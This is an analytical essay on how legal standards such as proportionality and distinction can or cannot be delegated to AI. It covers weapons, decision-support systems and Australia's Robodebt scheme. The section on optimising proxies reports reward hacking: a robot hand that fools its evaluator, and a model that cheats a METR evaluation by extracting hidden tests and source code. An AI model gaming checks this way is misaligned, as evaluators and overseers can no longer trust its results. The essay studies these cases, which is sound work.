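# Objective and subjective standards in decisions delegated to AI

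## What do "objective" and "subjective" mean in a decision handed to a machine?

Armed forces and public agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare, and sometimes carry out, decisions governed by law. Developers build these systems around measurable quantities, such as the share of photographs that a program labels correctly. Many legal norms instead use terms such as the "reasonable" care a driver must take or the "excessive" harm to civilians that an attack in war must not cause. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers disagree about whether a machine can apply such norms, and much of their disagreement is framed in terms of "objective" and "subjective", words that have several meanings. Much of the debate concerns the laws of war, or international humanitarian law, which are the treaties and customs that limit how the parties to an armed conflict may fight.

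One decision is enough to bring out the different meanings. An air-defence radar stands in a yard beside an apartment block, and a commander must decide whether to strike it. Software has matched the radar's signal to a known enemy type, and it gives an estimate of six dead residents if the strike goes ahead tonight. (The numbers in this example, here and further on, are invented for illustration.)

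### Four contrasts in one decision

Observation or calculation can settle some of the commander's questions, such as whether the object is a radar, whether it is transmitting, and how many people sleep in the block. These criteria are measurable, even when nobody knows the answers. The commander may have no way of counting the residents tonight, but a later count could show that the estimate was wrong. Whether the deaths would be excessive is an evaluative criterion. Someone could know every fact about the radar and the building and still have to weigh six deaths against the military gain.

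Lawyers use the words differently, to distinguish whose view of the situation counts. Under a subjective test, a court asks what the actor believed or intended. Under an objective test, it asks what a reasonable person in the actor's position would have thought or done. Suppose the commander sincerely believed the block was abandoned, though washing hung from half the balconies. A subjective test would excuse the mistake, but an objective test might not. Townley (2017), in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards*, gives a parallel from American discrimination law. A constitutional claim of racial discrimination requires proof of intent to discriminate, whereas a claim under Title VII, the employment statute, can proceed on evidence that a practice had an unequal effect.

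Lawmakers also choose how much of a norm to fix in advance. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, and somebody has to decide what it requires, given the road, weather and traffic that day. For the radar, "no strikes within 300 metres of a dwelling" would be a rule and "no excessive harm" is a standard. According to Townley, some participants suggested the 300-metre figure during discussion of the draft rules for protecting civilians that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) drew up in 1956. Rules tend to use measurable criteria because those are easy to apply, but the outcome under a standard can also depend on a plain fact. For example, a commander who must verify a target as far as is "feasible" is working under a standard, but whether the commander met it may depend on whether a drone was free to take a second look.

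The level of agreement on a question does not show whether the question is evaluative or factual. If the strike would kill two hundred residents and destroy one parked lorry, almost everyone would call the harm excessive, but "excessive" would still be an evaluative criterion, not a measurement. If two analysts disagree over whether the object in the yard is a radar or a satellite dish, one of them is wrong, because the question is factual despite their disagreement.

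The meanings can shift within a few paragraphs of one article. Schuller (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill*, first uses "objective" for measurable, fact-based goals, and soon afterwards for a level of performance that lawyers accept as reasonable. Calling criteria "measurable" or "evaluative" is clearer, and it reserves "objective test" and "subjective test" for the legal sense.

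### The duties that apply to the strike

The norms for the radar are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Under the duty of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must always tell civilians apart from combatants, and civilian objects apart from military objectives. They may direct their operations only against military objectives.

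Under Article 52(2), objects are military objectives if they meet two conditions. They must "by their nature, location, purpose or use make an effective contribution to military action", and destroying, capturing or neutralising them must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. The radar meets the first condition by its nature, since armies build such equipment for fighting. A school could meet it only in some other way, such as through its use if soldiers were firing from its windows. A radar that its crew has stripped and abandoned may fail the second condition because attacking it would no longer offer such an advantage. If an attacker doubts whether a dwelling such as the apartment block serves a military purpose, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it does not. Much of this is measurable, though "effective" and "definite" already call for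 some appraisal.

Even once the radar counts as a military objective, the law still protects the residents. The principle of proportionality, set out in Article 51(5)(b), prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental death or injury among civilians, damage to civilian objects, or a mixture of these, if the harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". As *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) emphasises, combatants may lawfully attack knowing that civilians will be harmed, provided that the target is military, that they have kept the harm as low as they can, and that the harm is proportionate to the gain. Both the harm and the gain are forecasts, and analysts can test forecasts of casualties against what later happens. But Article 51(5)(b) gives no common unit for six deaths and a safer route for aircraft, and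 no ratio at which harm becomes excessive.

Article 57 adds the duty to take precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise incidental civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they should expect it to cause excessive harm, and an attack already under way must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The attacker must give civilians an effective warning of any attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

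Minimising harm and judging whether it is excessive are easy to confuse, because both involve expected casualties. Suppose the planners can use a large bomb tonight (six expected deaths), a small missile tonight (three), or the same missile at noon, when most residents are out (one). A computer can rank those options, but the ranking does not show whether even one death is excessive for an attack on this radar. A planner who chooses the large bomb when the missile could feasibly gain the same advantage breaches Article 57, even if six deaths would not have been excessive.

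### The reasonable commander

The treaty does not specify who decides what is excessive. Townley credits the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the United Nations court for crimes committed in the wars of the 1990s, with bringing the "reasonable commander" to prominence. A committee that advised the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia had proposed that standard in 2000. The tribunal's own test comes from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the trial of the man who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994. The trial judges asked whether someone who was reasonably well informed, stood in the attacker's actual position and made "reasonable use of the information available" could have expected the attack to cause excessive civilian casualties.

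Under the formula, judges take the situation and information of the actual attacker, but ask how a reasonable person in the attacker's place would have reasoned. So the commander who overlooked the washing on the balconies cannot rely on his sincerity, because a reasonable person with the same pictures would have noticed it. A commander whose pictures really did show a ruin is in a better position, provided that he made all feasible checks.

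The decision is judged without hindsight. *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the ICTY's summary of the case, cites the treaty words "expected" and "anticipated", which refer to the attacker's forecast rather than the damage done. In one of the shellings, about half of the victims were soldiers, but the judges still found that the attack, when it was conceived, was clearly expected to cause excessive civilian harm. By the same reasoning, a strike on the radar is unlawful if a reasonable commander would have expected a massacre for a trivial gain, even if nobody is killed because the residents happened to be at a wedding.

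*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* traces the emphasis on information back to the "Rendulic Rule", named after a German general. A tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on the charge of using scorched-earth tactics because, from his position, he could have concluded that the circumstances allowed them. As a result, two people who look at the same wounded soldier may owe him different things. An infantryman in the trench can hear him scream and see that he has dropped his rifle, while a helicopter crew overhead may be unable to tell.

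Proportionality is thus an objective test in law, though commentators and governments still call it subjective. Townley cites the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which describes the system as based "to some extent on a subjective evaluation", and a 2006 United States submission to a federal court that the answers to proportionality questions "tend to be subjective". Calling the test "inherently subjective" is correct if it means that the facts alone do not settle the answer and a person has to weigh things that share no common unit, but wrong if it means that the commander's own opinion settles the matter. Even if a commander sincerely gives no weight to the lives of enemy civilians, a court applying the Galić formula can hold that no reasonable person would have reached that commander's opinion about the six residents.

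Townley treats the legal standard of the reasonable commander as partly objective and partly subjective, and more subjective than the reasonable person of civil law, because judges credit the commander with specialised knowledge that an ordinary passer-by lacks. The international lawyer Michael Bothe, whom he cites, found the standard unsatisfactory for a related reason and wanted it defined "in more civilian terms". Both concerns bear on who sets the weights. An objective test moves that choice from the individual attacker to a community of reasonable people, but who belongs to that community is still open to argument.

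When they ratified the Protocol, the United Kingdom and a number of other states declared that they understood military advantage as the advantage of the attack considered as a whole. The radar's value may then lie in an operation planned for tomorrow that the pilot knows nothing about. During the negotiations, the British delegation asked whether a soldier should apply proportionality on the facts known to him or on those known to his superiors. The same question arises for a weapon whose computer has the radar's signal but not the campaign plan.

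An unlawful attack is not automatically a crime. According to the ICTY, a conviction for launching a disproportionate attack also requires proof that the accused acted wilfully and knew of the circumstances that created the expectation of excessive casualties. "Wilfully" covers recklessness but not negligence. A careless commander can therefore fail the objective test for a lawful attack and still lack the state of mind required for a conviction.

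### How the two legal debates cross

The laws of war have never settled on a single type of norm. Townley traces two old arguments through the drafting of Additional Protocol I, one about rules and standards and the other about objective and subjective tests, and finds every sort of mixture. One provision, which is close to a rule, bans bombarding a town by treating several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives in it as one. Some states wanted this ban to depend on whether separate attacks were "reasonably possible", but others objected that only the attacker could then decide. The ban on destroying food and water supplies includes a subjective test, because it applies to destruction for the specific purpose of denying people their sustenance.

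The proportionality rule moved the other way, from a geographical limit to a balancing test. Under the ICRC's 1956 draft, an attack on a town was not to cause losses beyond the immediate surroundings of the target. Sweden tried and failed to put something similar into the Protocol, and the states adopted the balancing test instead. One objection at the conference was that this made the protection of civilians depend on "subjective decisions taken by a single person", the commander. The definition of a military objective changed in a similar way. The Hague air-warfare rules of 1923, which never took effect, listed lawful targets, and the Protocol replaced lists with a case-by-case inquiry.

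A standard can produce something like a rule in practice. "Feasible" is one of the most open terms in law, yet the American Joint Staff's review of the Protocol called the precautions in Article 57 a "checklist". Software can help with a checklist, and can record whether anyone looked at fresh imagery before the strike. That record shows whether the staff followed a procedure, which is some evidence that they took care but doesn't prove that they took enough.

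Townley argues that the ICTY pushed the law towards standards because courts work after the event and can examine each case at length. He sees human-rights organisations, UN bodies and the public more recently pushing it towards rules. They want to judge attacks within days, and they can see craters and casualties but not the attacker's targeting files, so rules that outsiders can check suit them better. He places part of the campaign against autonomous weapons in this movement, since some campaigners call the whole class "inherently indiscriminate", although a weapon used against an isolated tank formation might endanger no civilians.

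His best example of the risk is another ICTY trial, that of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina. The trial judges treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a lawful target as unlawful attacks, and inferred culpable intent from the 4.5 per cent of shells that fell outside that limit. Military lawyers protested that the judges had inferred criminality from effects without understanding what the attacker knew or intended. The appeal judges rejected the 200-metre measure in 2012.

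Townley calls a test objective when its measure of lawfulness is extrinsic to the attacker, for example the likely conduct of a reasonable person in the same position. A limit of 200 metres is also extrinsic, since it does not depend on what the attacker privately thought. The two tests are very different for someone designing a machine, because a program can calculate a distance but needs some substitute for an appraisal to apply a reasonable person's view. The contrast between measurable and evaluative criteria therefore needs separate treatment alongside the two legal contrasts.

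### What there is to delegate

Handing the decision about the radar to a machine could mean delegating any or all of three tasks. The first is choosing the criterion, for example that strikes with more than five expected civilian deaths need a general's approval. The second is applying it to the case, for example by finding that the estimate is six. The third is acting on the result by firing or holding fire.

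A decision-support system, which gives a human decision-maker estimates, rankings or recommendations, takes over part of the work of applying a standard, but a person still acts. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those tasks. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* includes in this category weapons that predate the current wave of AI, such as the guns that warships have used for decades to intercept incoming missiles, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radio signals. An anti-radiation missile could destroy the radar in the yard by applying a measurable criterion, the match between a signal and a stored profile. That process takes no account of the people asleep next door, so proportionality is judged only if whoever launches the missile judges it beforehand.

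Delegating the choice of criterion is harder to notice, because it can happen while engineers build the system. Many AI systems learn from examples. To produce a radar detector, engineers collect images that people have labelled "radar" or "not radar", have the program classify them, compute a score for how far its answers are from the labels, and adjust the program's internal numbers to lower the score. They repeat this many thousands of times. The score is the training target, which engineers also call the objective function, the loss or, when the aim is to raise it, the reward. Here "objective" has yet another sense and means a goal.

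Suppose the score counts errors. One detector misses ten radars in a thousand images. Another misses none but labels eight civilian objects as radars. The second scores better, but an army that fires on its output would hit more civilian objects. The engineers can fix this by giving a false alarm more weight than a miss, but then they have to decide how much more. Every image has a correct label, so the criterion for each image is measurable. The relative weight of the two kinds of error is an evaluative judgement, and if nobody makes it deliberately, the plain count weights them equally.

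The score may also be a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something people want but no one has labelled. Expected civilian deaths are a natural but narrow proxy for the civilian side of Article 51(5)(b), which also covers injuries and damage to homes. Training a system only to keep expected deaths low would not teach it to choose a strike that leaves the apartment block standing over one that destroys it while the residents are out.

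## What happens when a standard is replaced by something measurable?

Schuller, a US Marine officer at the Naval War College, asked which duties in the laws of war keep their meaning when expressed as proxies such as expected civilian deaths.

### Goals that a program can count

According to Schuller, a lawyer who reviews a new weapon needs to know whom it will kill and what it will destroy, and how the software produces those results matters less. The lawyer therefore needs a required level of performance, which Schuller places somewhere between human performance and perfection. Programmers then have to give the software goals that reach that level. Schuller argues that these goals must be numerically quantifiable for the foreseeable future, citing a January 2018 interview with machine-learning experts at OpenAI.

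"Do not kill more than five civilians" is a goal of this kind, as long as the system can tell who is a civilian, but "Do the right thing" is not. Programmers can look for numbers that approximate what they mean by the right thing, but he expects these proxies to be good enough for only some tasks. So whether an AI weapon can comply with the law depends partly on the task, and he objects to sweeping verdicts either way.

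A limit of five deaths is a poor translation of the proportionality rule. It permits five deaths for the radar beside the apartment block and five for a parked lorry, and it forbids six whatever the target. Schuller gives two extremes. Most military leaders would refuse to bomb an orphanage to kill one soldier on its roof, while an army that called off every attack that might kill a civilian would lose the war. He says people cannot agree where to draw the line between those extremes, but their disagreement does not make a line impossible, which seems right. But if officers and lawyers did settle on a line, they would be deciding how much a life weighs against a military gain, and the number would only record their decision.

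His clearest example of the difference is a civilian one. Google's search engine has done well if the user clicks on the first result, and YouTube's, in his account, has done well if people keep clicking on videos. Both companies can count these clicks. If YouTube's managers instead told their engineers to show people what they "should" see after typing in a white-supremacist slogan, the managers would first have to decide what that was. They would then need a way to tell whether they had succeeded. The obvious measure is a fall in searches for the slogan, but that would not show that anyone had changed their mind.

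### The submarine hunter and Surrender Bot

Schuller thinks AI suits the military task of hunting submarines with an unmanned submarine. The vessel's software combines intercepted signals with the sound of a contact and the way it manoeuvres, rules out sea life and friendly vessels, and calculates the probability that the contact is an enemy submarine. If the probability is above a cut-off that humans have set, the vessel attacks. Programmers can also forbid some attacks outright, such as those on a submarine in harbour or close to an unidentified vessel. Few civilians travel at the depths where submarines operate, so mistakes are less likely to kill any. Whether the contact is an enemy submarine is also a question of fact.

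Even here, choosing the cut-off takes an evaluative judgement, as weighting the errors did in the radar detector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the percentages are accurate and the cut-off is just below 95. Of every 200 contacts that the software puts at 95 per cent, ten will be something else. Schuller leaves humans to decide whether firing ten torpedoes by mistake is tolerable, but they decide once, in advance, for every contact the vessel will meet.

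For contrast, he imagines a robot called Surrender Bot, which an army sends first into enemy-held buildings. It carries a laser that cuts through body armour, and it learns on the battlefield which uses of the laser make enemy soldiers surrender. The army has a humane purpose, to win with as few enemy deaths as possible. Fixed rules stop the robot from attacking anyone who has surrendered or is wounded. The robot works very well. It usually kills leaders first, sometimes cuts off legs, and sometimes injures one soldier so that his screams will persuade the others to surrender.

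The laws of war forbid using a lawful weapon in a way intended to cause unnecessary suffering. People disagree about what that means even in simple cases. A soldier who twists a bayonet after stabbing an enemy may be causing needless pain, or may be ensuring a lawful kill. To turn the principle into instructions for Surrender Bot, lawyers and programmers would have to list the injuries it must not inflict and assume that it might use any method they left out. They could restrict it to killing instantly or holding fire, but then the enemy could predict its behavior, and it might kill more people than necessary. Schuller thinks that suffering may be harder to quantify than proportionality, because every attack causes a great deal of suffering and there is no clear legal benchmark to weigh it against.

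Surrenders are easy to count, but the count leaves out how Surrender Bot obtains them. Judged by that count alone, the robot would be a great success.

Schuller also claims more broadly that "there is no such thing as subjective AI". Computers have no instincts, values or judgement, he argues, and an AI system values its goal no more than a sewing machine values the clothes it helps to make. He calls its answers objective "by definition", because humans programmed it to reach an established level of performance. But he concedes that the goals may reflect the programmers' own value judgements, and for a court that concession matters more than the broader claim. If a designer believes that one of his own soldiers is worth ten foreign civilians and writes that ratio into the training target, the ratio is still his opinion, even though the program will apply it consistently.

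The argument also assumes that somebody writes the goal down, but engineers do not always have to. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023), an article about using legal language to give AI its goals, describes a robot hand that researchers trained in 2017 to grasp a ball. A human evaluator watched the hand and supplied the rewards, so nobody had to write a formula for grasping. Developers now commonly use human judgements to train language models. Schuller is right in the limited sense that the computer still works with a number, but that number can come from people's verdicts without anyone first defining the standard in quantities.

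### The cost of deciding in advance

Lawmakers had to choose between numerical rules and standards that require judgment long before software existed. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyzes the choice in economic terms. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content beforehand. Standards tend to cost more to use, because people have to interpret them when deciding how to act and courts have to interpret them again when judging what people did. When people can find out cheaply what a rule requires, their conduct is also more likely to reflect the rule's content than the content a court will later give a standard.

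The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends largely on how often the situation arises. Suppose a legislature spends 100 days drafting a rule or 10 days drafting a standard, and each case then takes one day to resolve under the rule and ten under the standard. After ten cases both have taken 110 days, and from the eleventh case onwards the rule takes less time overall. Drivers choose a speed millions of times a day, so a limit of 50 km/h soon saves more work than it took to set. Strikes on radars are much rarer, though a long war may involve enough of them for a headquarters to want a table of permitted distances.

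Such a table will sometimes give the wrong answer. Lawyers call a rule overinclusive when it forbids conduct that its purpose gives no reason to forbid, and underinclusive when it permits conduct that it was meant to prevent. The rule "No strikes within 300 metres of a dwelling" is both. It would forbid a small missile strike on a radar 250 metres from an empty farmhouse, even if the strike would harm nobody. It would allow a large bomb on a radar beside a crowded market if there were no dwelling within 300 metres.

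Kaplow points out that this problem comes partly from how detailed the rule is, which is separate from whether lawmakers settle its content before or after people act. A more complicated rule could set one distance for small missiles and another for large bombs, make an exception for empty buildings, and add markets, schools and bus stations to the list of protected places. It would lead to fewer mistakes, but people would have to spend longer writing it and working out what it required.

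Even a precise rule leaves some choices to the person who turns it into code. Nay cites a 2013 experiment in which 52 programmers each automated the enforcement of simple speed limits. When run on the same real-world data, their programs differed significantly in the number and type of citations they issued. One possible reason is that a speed limit doesn't specify whether a car that drifts above and below it for a minute has committed one offence or several, so each programmer has to decide.

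### A separate instruction for every case

If software can search a rule of any length instantly, much of the burden of using detailed rules disappears. Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that lawmakers will no longer need to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would enact a goal, and machines would translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". Someone facing a legal choice would receive the command for that situation, called a micro-directive. On a wet bend at dusk, for example, a display in the car would read "38 km/h", so the driver would not have to work out what reasonable care required.

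This would be an attractive solution to Kaplow's problem because the command is as easy to follow as a speed limit but also accounts for the rain, the light and the state of the tyres, as a judge applying a standard would.

Someone still has to choose an aim when a system can predict the consequences of each option. Suppose a system can predict exactly how many people will be injured at the bend each year at any speed. The number is four at 60 km/h, one at 40, and zero at 20, but at 20 the traffic backs up into the town. (These numbers are also invented.) The system cannot choose a speed from these predictions until someone has decided how much delay is worth accepting to prevent an injury.

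Casey and Niblett address this by having lawmakers set the goal, but that demands a lot of lawmakers. A legislature that writes "reasonable care" can leave courts to work out the tradeoff between delay and injury case by case. For the catalogue, it would have to settle that tradeoff before the machines started work or leave it to the engineers. Similarly, a catalogue of lawful strikes would need a ratio of civilian harm to military advantage, which the states that wrote "excessive" into Additional Protocol I did not give.

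Designers could avoid stating an aim by having the system predict how a court would rule. The weights would then come from past decisions, and the designers would have to choose whose decisions to use and how to handle disagreements between judges.

The legal scholar John McGinnis expects the same technology to help standards. In Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, he says that a disadvantage of standards is uncertainty about how they will be applied, and that better legal search and prediction reduce it. The law can then keep its standards and evolve as courts meet new situations. On this view, a driver's lawyer might use software to forecast what a judge would call reasonable, but the judge would still decide, whereas a micro-directive would settle the matter before the driver reached the bend.

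Another concern is the loss of impersonal, general rules. *The Death of Law* (Endicott and Yeung, 2021) examines proposals to replace them with personalised norms, and what this would mean for the rule of law. With a posted speed limit, everyone on the road can see what the law requires of everyone else. If each driver were instead shown a personal limit, a pedestrian watching a car go past would not know whether the driver was breaking the law, and a driver given a low limit might not be able to find out why.

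### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, shows how much harm a simple substitution can do. It used automated averaging, not AI. The government ran it from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services looked for overpaid benefits. The department took a person's employment income for the whole year from tax records and divided it evenly across the fortnights of that year. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. If they didn't, it demanded some of the benefit back.

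Suppose, as an illustration, that a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, claims benefits and correctly reports an income of zero. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which comes to A$1,000 when spread over 26 fortnights. The yearly total is right, but the figure for every fortnight is wrong. It is A$1,000 too low while she is working, which makes no difference because she is not claiming anything then. It is A$1,000 too high while she is unemployed. Say that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 40 cents for every dollar earned. The department would calculate that she should have received only A$100, and over 13 fortnights she would appear to owe A$5,200. She owes nothing. (All these amounts are invented.)

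Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and claimed a student benefit only in the second half, after she had stopped work to study. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, writes in The Conversation that her 2019 test case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful. Whiteford had warned about the averaging in 2017, and he told ANU Reporter that he had thought "they can't possibly have done that" at the time.

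The department had used averages before, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that the figure matched their actual income. According to extracts that Self-Employed Australia published from the Royal Commission's report, under Robodebt the department applied the average automatically unless it had received and accepted other information, and it aimed to remove its own staff from the process as far as possible. Those staff might have noticed that a claimant had spent half the year at university.

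Bad arithmetic was only part of the failure. The Royal Commission found that another department had advised that the averaging was unlawful, and that the proposal sent to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing that proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, whose 2017 investigation found the scheme consistent with the law. The scheme continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security legislation.

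By then, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the court judgment reported in *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds* (Jenkins, 2021). A court approved a further settlement in June 2026, and *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (SBS News, 2026) put the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended, among other remedies, that agencies that automate decisions open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts and give the people affected a clear way to seek review.

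Robodebt failed on a question of fact. A person's earnings in a given fortnight are measurable, so payslips or bank statements could show that the department's figure was wrong, which gave Amato something to prove. Suppose the department had instead automated the decision whether claimants had made "reasonable" efforts to find work, using the number of applications they sent. A claimant who had sent three careful applications could argue that this was reasonable, but no document could prove it, and the department could defend its number as one opinion among others. A bad proxy for an evaluative standard may therefore survive longer than Robodebt did.

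### Optimising a proxy

Robodebt's average was wrong from the start, but a proxy can also begin as a fairly good guide and become a bad one because a system optimises it. Nay argues that every reward used in training is a proxy to some extent, because people care about the results of all the actions a system might take in all possible situations, and training can cover only a few of them.

He imagines a woman who wants a comfortable old age and tells an AI financial adviser to maximise her expected wealth at retirement. The adviser chooses an extremely risky strategy, because a small chance of an enormous fortune can raise the expected figure even if she will probably end up poor. Its designers then tell it to maximise the probability that she will have a comfortable minimum. This time the adviser accumulates assets that look valuable on paper but would lose most of their value when sold.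 A cautious human adviser would probably have done well with either instruction, because he would not have considered such strategies. The software searches much more widely, so it finds strategies that satisfy the instruction without making a comfortable old age likely.

This can happen whenever the measure omits something people care about, but errors in the measure are enough to cause it. In the radar example, suppose that every available plan would kill three residents on average, and that the software's estimate for each plan is equally likely to be two or four, so it is right on average. The software compares ten plans, with independent errors, and recommends the one with the lowest estimate. All ten estimates will be four only once in 1,024 times. Otherwise the commander will see a plan with two expected deaths, when the true figure is three. The numbers are invented, but the effect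 is general. Each estimate is as accurate as before, but choosing the lowest of them almost always selects an underestimate.

Some systems can interfere with the measurement. A robot hand trained on an evaluator's rewards learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping the ball. Human judgement therefore does not solve the problem if people can see only part of what happens. More capable AI may not solve it either. Nay expects such AI to predict human intentions better, but he also quotes research which found that more capable agents often exploit a badly specified reward, scoring higher on the proxy and lower on what the designers wanted. He proposes giving the AI a legal standard in words, such as a financial adviser's duty to act in the client's interest, instead of turning the standard into a formula.

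Test scores are also proxies. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had trouble estimating the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time humans would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one case it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

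Counting cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the first two figures were 5 to 40 hours and 13 to 11,400 hours. The second interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

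The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations, and the choice between them depends on what the score is for. A company that wants software written has good reason to count a stolen answer as a failure. Someone worried about what the model might do on a badly secured network may find the theft more informative than an honest solution. Calling it cheating also takes some judgement, because METR's definition refers to solving a task within the "expected evaluation constraints", and someone has to decide what those constraints were. The evaluators also thought the wording of prompts and tasks could affect how often a model cheats.

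METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

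## Is telling a combatant from a civilian a question of fact?

Schuller thought distinction was better suited to a machine than the other duties he examined. His unmanned submarine only has to work out whether a contact is an enemy submarine, and he believes the problem on land has the same form. The question is "binary" because each person either is a lawful target or is not. In his view, it is hard to answer only because places like cities are cluttered and human behaviour is ambiguous. If he is right, better sensors should improve the answers, though in 2019 he doubted that existing technology could tell a fighter from a nearby civilian in a crowded street.

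A yes-or-no question, such as "Was the harm excessive?", is not necessarily a question of fact. What makes a target lawful also varies. A tank is a target because of what it is, a hotel because of who is staying there, and a civilian because of what she is doing and for what purpose. Schuller's claim holds much better for some of these cases than for others.

### Tanks, hotels and buses

The question is most clearly one of fact for equipment that armies build for fighting. Nathan Wood, who researches the ethics and laws of war, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that identifying such equipment is a fairly straightforward matter of object recognition. Fighter jets fly far faster than airliners, warships look unlike any civilian ship, and an incoming missile can only be hostile. Uniformed soldiers are nearly as easy to identify, and Wood says machines can already match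 clothing to an enemy uniform. The law protects an army's medical staff and chaplains, so a uniform isn't conclusive, but whether someone is a medic is still a question of fact.

A weapon detects physical signs of a target, but other things can produce the same signs. Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, explained the problem in a 2019 paper on "target profiles", the conditions under which a weapon applies force. An anti-vehicle mine may explode under anything that presses on it with more than 150 kilograms, whether a tank or a school bus. An anti-personnel mine may need only 10 kilograms, so a soldier or a small child can set it off. A very narrow profile may miss real targets, while a crude one will hit more of the wrong things. Cameras have the same problem with people. Article 36's *Targeting People* (2019) explains that cameras capture contours,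 features and gestures, which serve as "proxy indicators" of a human being. Better engineering can narrow the gap between what a weapon detects and what it is meant to hit, as Schuller's account suggests.

Other objects are civilian unless their location, use or purpose makes them military. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives an example of each: a hill, a hotel that temporarily houses troops, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Each is a military objective only if it also meets the conditions about military action and advantage. A civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a target only while the army is using it that way. A weapon programmed to find such trucks could easily strike similar ones carrying families away from the fighting.

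Whether soldiers are using a truck is still a question of fact, but the answer can change within minutes. The bridge is a harder case because it looks like any other bridge until the troops arrive, so the attacker has to infer what the enemy plans to do. The enemy's plan is also a fact, and the attacker may turn out to be wrong about it, but a plan has no shape or heat signature that a programmer could put into a target profile.

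The ICRC says that the legal definitions of combatants and military objectives call for "context-specific and values-based assessments". The truck is difficult because its context changes, and a weapon that could watch it continuously might keep track of those changes. The terms "effective contribution" and "definite military advantage" also require value judgments. If one enemy officer spends a night in a hotel with two hundred tourists, everyone may agree on who is in which room and still disagree about whether the hotel is making an effective contribution to the enemy's military action.

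### Civilians who join in

Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. ICRC guidance from 2009, written by the lawyer Nils Melzer, sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected property. It must cause that harm directly, either by itself or as an integral part of a coordinated operation. And its purpose must be to support one party to the conflict at the expense of another, a condition known as the belligerent nexus.

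Suppose a woman in the apartment block beside the radar is standing on her balcony, looking at the sky and talking on the phone. If she is telling the radar's crew where the attacking aircraft are, she is probably taking a direct part in the fighting, but if she is telling her sister to stay indoors, she is not. A drone's camera would record the same picture in both cases. Intercepting the call might reveal what she is saying, so the example so far fits Schuller's account of a factual question with ambiguous evidence.

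Assessing causation takes judgement as well as evidence. Under the 2009 guidance, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is taking a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not, even though both loads may end up in the same gun. Even with a complete record of the lorry's journey, someone would still have to decide how close to the firing a driver must come before the contribution is direct.

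Deciding whether an act has a belligerent nexus requires interpreting what the act is for. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he wants to sell them for profit, he remains protected, but if he is taking them to help the enemy, he can be targeted while he does so. Under the 2009 guidance, the test is the purpose of the act itself, not the private feelings of the person doing it. A villager whom fighters force to carry out an attack may hate doing it and still be taking part in hostilities.

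Wood suggests avoiding most of this with a cautious program that treats a person as a civilian unless they are armed and using the weapon in a way that makes them a target, for instance by pointing it at friendly troops. He accepts that such a program would miss lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by phone and people who plant roadside bombs. In effect he replaces a standard with a rule, and when the rule is wrong, it usually spares someone the army could lawfully have attacked.

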